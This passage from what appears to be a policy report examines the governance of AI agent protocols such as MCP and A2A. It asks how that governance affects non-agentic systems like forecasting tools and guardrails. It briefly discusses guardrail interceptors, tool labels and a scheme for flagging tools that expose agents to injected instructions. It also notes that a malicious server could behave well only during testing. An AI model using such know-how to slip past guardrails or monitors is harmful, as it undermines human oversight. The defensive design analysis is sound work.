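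At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, a committee of ten randomly selected participants appoints many of the leaders. Terms are usually two years, and 20 participants can petition to start a recall, whereas MCP's contributors have no way to remove a lead maintainer. Large companies still have a lot of influence at the IETF because they can pay staff to take part full-time.

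Bucknall and colleagues conclude that too few people and companies make the decisions about AI agent protocols, given that these may become critical infrastructure. They worry that the lead maintainers could steer MCP towards their employer's products, or leave out a security feature that their employer doesn't want, though they don't claim that anyone has abused this power. They also acknowledge that a small group might improve security faster. The July 2026 revision is some evidence for this, since the maintainers broke compatibility with existing software to fix the design, a change that a larger committee might have argued over for years.

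### Neutral between whom?

In its defence, the foundation argues that companies will build on a protocol only if no competitor controls it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) points out that A2A's supporters include direct competitors. If one vendor owned the protocol, the others would have to accept that vendor's plans and release dates. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, also welcome an early move to a neutral organisation, because programs can keep working together only if someone manages new versions and tests. Most of these researchers work for Microsoft, a platinum member of the foundation.

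The argument is convincing about vendors, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and both use MCP. But the foundation promises neutrality between companies that make agents, not between agents and other designs. Its statement describes every project it hosts by what the project does for agents.

Platinum members have no obvious reason to promote a replacement for agents, but they have less reason to obstruct a system sold alongside agents, such as LawZero's planned guardrail. LawZero could join a working group and write proposals, but a silver or associate membership would not give it a seat on either governing body.

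Large customers may be the most useful allies for builders of non-agentic systems. A bank that runs agents wants to know what a tool will do before an agent uses it, and a Predictor needs the same information. The Linux Foundation's cloud-computing foundation has a separate advisory body for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. Bucknall and colleagues note that the Agentic AI Foundation has nothing similar. Creating one would give banks and hospitals a formal way to advise the foundation, and builders of non-agentic systems could benefit without needing seats.

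### How a change gets in

A developer can add private information to a tool without asking anyone, by putting it in the tool's `_meta` field under a name that begins with the developer's own domain. Other people's clients will ignore it unless their developers add support.

An extension is more formal. It has its own maintainers and version numbers, and clients and servers declare whether they support it. A group of forecasting companies could maintain an extension for years without requiring any work from agent makers, but agent makers could also ignore it.

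Since 2026, a technical proposal to change the core protocol has also needed a test in the conformance suite, a set of automatic checks, before it can become final. The maintainers use the same suite to grade MCP's official libraries. MCP's rules let people take disputes about what a test should require to the core maintainers.

In 2025 the Model Context Protocol's maintainers added a way to send several requests in one batch, then dropped it in the next version less than three months later. The protocol's lifecycle policy now requires at least twelve months between the release that marks a feature as deprecated and its removal, or at least 90 days if the feature poses an active security risk that nobody can fix another way. Sampling, which the maintainers deprecated on 28 July 2026, will therefore normally stay until at least 28 July 2027. According to the protocol's list of deprecated features,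 the maintainers had not yet removed anything under the policy when the July 2026 version came out.

Twelve months' notice protects builders of non-agentic systems as much as anyone. But one accepted ground for deprecating a feature is "negligible adoption" relative to the work of maintaining it. MCP collects no shared usage data, so its maintainers rely on what library developers report. Resources, which suit non-agentic systems well, could look unused if nearly every client were an agent that fetched its data through tools. No accepted proposal would retire resources, but the developers of a few non-agentic clients would struggle to show that resources were worth keeping.

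### What the governance-gaps study found

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) ask whether agents could use existing protocols to make decisions together under agreed rules. Their example is five agents deciding whether a proposed computer system meets a company's compliance requirements.

Researchers drew up six requirements from organisational theory, earlier research on multi-agent systems, and business regulations. They then read the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June 2026 and judged whether each protocol supported each requirement fully, partly or not at all.

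| Requirement | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial |
| Structured argument | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent |
| Keeping a record of dissent | Absent | Absent |
| Referring a decision to a person | Absent | Absent |
| A tamper-evident record that others can replay | Partial | Absent |

MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12, where full support earned two points and partial support earned one. None of the five protocols scored more than 2.

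Kang and Diponegoro ran no experiment, so the scores depend on how they read the documents and how strictly they defined each requirement. An A2A task can pause for approval, and an MCP server can request input from the user. Kang and Diponegoro count neither as referring a decision to a person, because the protocols don't specify when a decision should be referred. In their example, the agents must refer the case to a vice-president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A could carry that instruction as text, but it has no standard way for the other agents to recognise or enforce it.

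The MCP score is also slightly out of date. MCP earned its one point partly for sessions, which the maintainers removed a month later. The July version documents how to trace a call from one program to the next, but these traces aren't tamper-proof.

Most of these requirements concern groups of agents. A Predictor doesn't need to vote or have its dissent recorded. The confidence rule and the tamper-evident record would be useful to it, because a company that acts on a probability may later have to show what the estimate was. Kang and Diponegoro think that A2A's extensions could in theory meet all six requirements, but found that nobody had proposed one that did. For A2A at least, the gaps seem to be due more to a lack of interest than to any technical obstacle.

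### Declaring what a tool changes

MCP's four existing labels don't show whether a tool's effects are reversible. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), from the makers of software that sits between agents and servers, describes a proposal for three more labels, which would mark tools that read private data, tools that can send data out, and tools whose effects are reversible.

Several other proposals overlap with this one. GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted labels for trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in their own products. The MCP group on annotations also lists a draft on "preflight checks", which, depending on its final form, could help a system that has to estimate a call's effects in advance.

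A company using a guardrail would gain most, since the guardrail could let reversible calls through more readily, and ordinary agents would gain for the same reason. But according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) post on annotations, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox. Businesses want more labels than MCP has.

Most of the work would fall to the people who write servers. Many of them don't use the existing labels, so a fifth label would probably be missing from most tools for years. A label of "reversible" or "irreversible" also wouldn't adequately describe a hotel booking that is free to cancel until Friday and costs €200 to cancel afterwards. A more useful declaration would name the tool that undoes the action and give the deadline and fee. No accepted proposal contains this suggestion.

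Independent testing could help make tools' labels accurate, which adding more labels would not do. Another suggestion is for a registry to run each tool on a copy of a service, compare the data before and after, and sign the result. Luo and colleagues do a similar check of an application's final state when they train agents. Testing would be expensive for tools that need private accounts, and a malicious server could behave well only during the test.

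### A field for probability

A standard field for probability would let a script recognise an estimate from any provider. The July version of MCP made this a little easier, because a tool's structured output can now be any JSON value, including a bare number. But 0.2 might be a probability, a discount or a price in euros. A useful standard would specify at least which statement the number refers to and when the estimate was made.

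No accepted MCP proposal covers this, so it is also a suggestion. It would help forecasting services, guardrails and any scaffold that compares an estimate with a threshold. Some agent developers might use it too, judging by Kang and Diponegoro's confidence rule. It would take little effort, because two providers could agree on an extension and publish it without waiting for anyone else.

The bigger risk is that people would trust the field too much. A language model can write "0.2" without having calculated anything, and its guess would look the same as a well-tested forecast. The extension could link to the provider's past forecasts and their outcomes, so that customers could check how well calibrated the forecasts were.

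### A read-only profile

A profile is a named subset of a standard. Under a read-only profile, a server would offer only tools that change nothing, and would refuse every other call even if the client knew the tool's name. A hospital could then connect a non-agentic system to ten servers without checking every tool on each one.

Another suggestion is to make a read-only mode standard across MCP. GitHub's server already has one, but no accepted proposal would make it standard. It would help any company that wants an agent to do research without taking actions, for example to write reports. Server developers would have to maintain and test a second mode, and tie it to the user's credentials to make it reliable.

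"Read-only" would also need a careful definition, because even a web fetcher can leak data when combined with other tools. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's scheme for handling such combinations. Kellogg marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to instructions from strangers, and blue if it can do something an attacker would want to trigger. An agent can use tools of either colour but should avoid mixing the two. The colours fit in `_meta`, so a company can adopt the scheme today for its own tools. A strict read-only profile would exclude every blue tool, including web fetchers that can leak data.

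### A standard place for a check

The most advanced of these ideas is a standard way to insert checks, which MCP calls interceptors, between an agent and its tools. Interceptors have their own working group, which also intends to cover operations outside MCP, such as generating text with a language model, according to Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*.

Companies already sell or build checks of this kind, but each check works differently. The description of a talk at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) compares this to the problem MCP was meant to solve, since each pairing of a guardrail with an agent platform may need its own connector.

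Slides by Bloomberg (2026) propose two types of interceptor: validators, which check messages, and mutators, which alter them, for example by removing a customer's name. Each validator would state which operations it checks and whether it acts on the request or the response. Scientist AI could be a validator that examines every tool call before it reaches the server. It should run after any mutators. Otherwise, a mutator could change a payment from €140 to €1,400 after Scientist AI had approved it.

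LawZero would gain more from this change than from any of the others, because one connector could bring its guardrail to many companies' agents. Those companies could also replace a poor guardrail with a better one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security group describes interceptors as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent is running. Xiong and colleagues also think MCP needs controls in the host, because a tool's description can't guarantee that using the tool is safe in a particular case.

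Every check adds time, so a job with 50 calls would take 100 seconds longer if each check took two seconds. The company would also have to decide whether calls go through when the guardrail is unavailable. And the guardrail might need access to a lot of private information, because a request to delete a folder doesn't by itself show whether the user asked for that.

The proposal has moved slowly. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005*, a design note from a project that makes such checks, dates the original to November 2025 and the revision to April 2026. An experimental library exists, but the Model Context Protocol working group still lists the proposal as a draft. Bloomberg's slides present it as an extension, so agent makers could leave it out even if the core maintainers accept it. It would also do little to help Scientist AI replace agents.

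### Public standards bodies

Governments are also working on standards for agents but have produced little so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage the trusted adoption of agents and secure American dominance in the technology. As of 6 October, Bucknall and colleagues listed two outputs, neither of which is a standard: a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and a request for comments on agents' security.

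The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has begun writing standards for agents, as has the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The International Organization for Standardization has an AI committee whose work is relevant, but its standards so far are not specifically about agents.

Official standards could leave less room for other designs if they required approved products to be agents. Suppose a health service bought only certified agents, and certification required a system to accept whole jobs and report its progress. A system that only estimates risks would fail certification, however accurate it was.

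Standards based on what a system can do would have the opposite effect. If software needed an expensive audit before it could change patients' records, a predictor without permission to change them could skip the audit and would be cheaper to buy than an agent that needed one. A rule that certain actions must pass an independent check would also create customers for guardrails, as the US government's encryption rule helped spread HTTPS.

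NIST's concept paper is mildly encouraging because it covers authorisation, which concerns what a program may do, and its title includes software in general as well as agents. But the initiative as a whole aims to help people adopt agents, so NIST may not consider other designs unless someone raises them. The request for comments was one chance to do that.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that formal standards bodies may be too slow to compete with industry. They note that NIST is already engaging with the companies' own protocols. If NIST eventually bases official standards on MCP, it could copy the protocol's lack of labels along with its message format, unless MCP's maintainers add the labels first.
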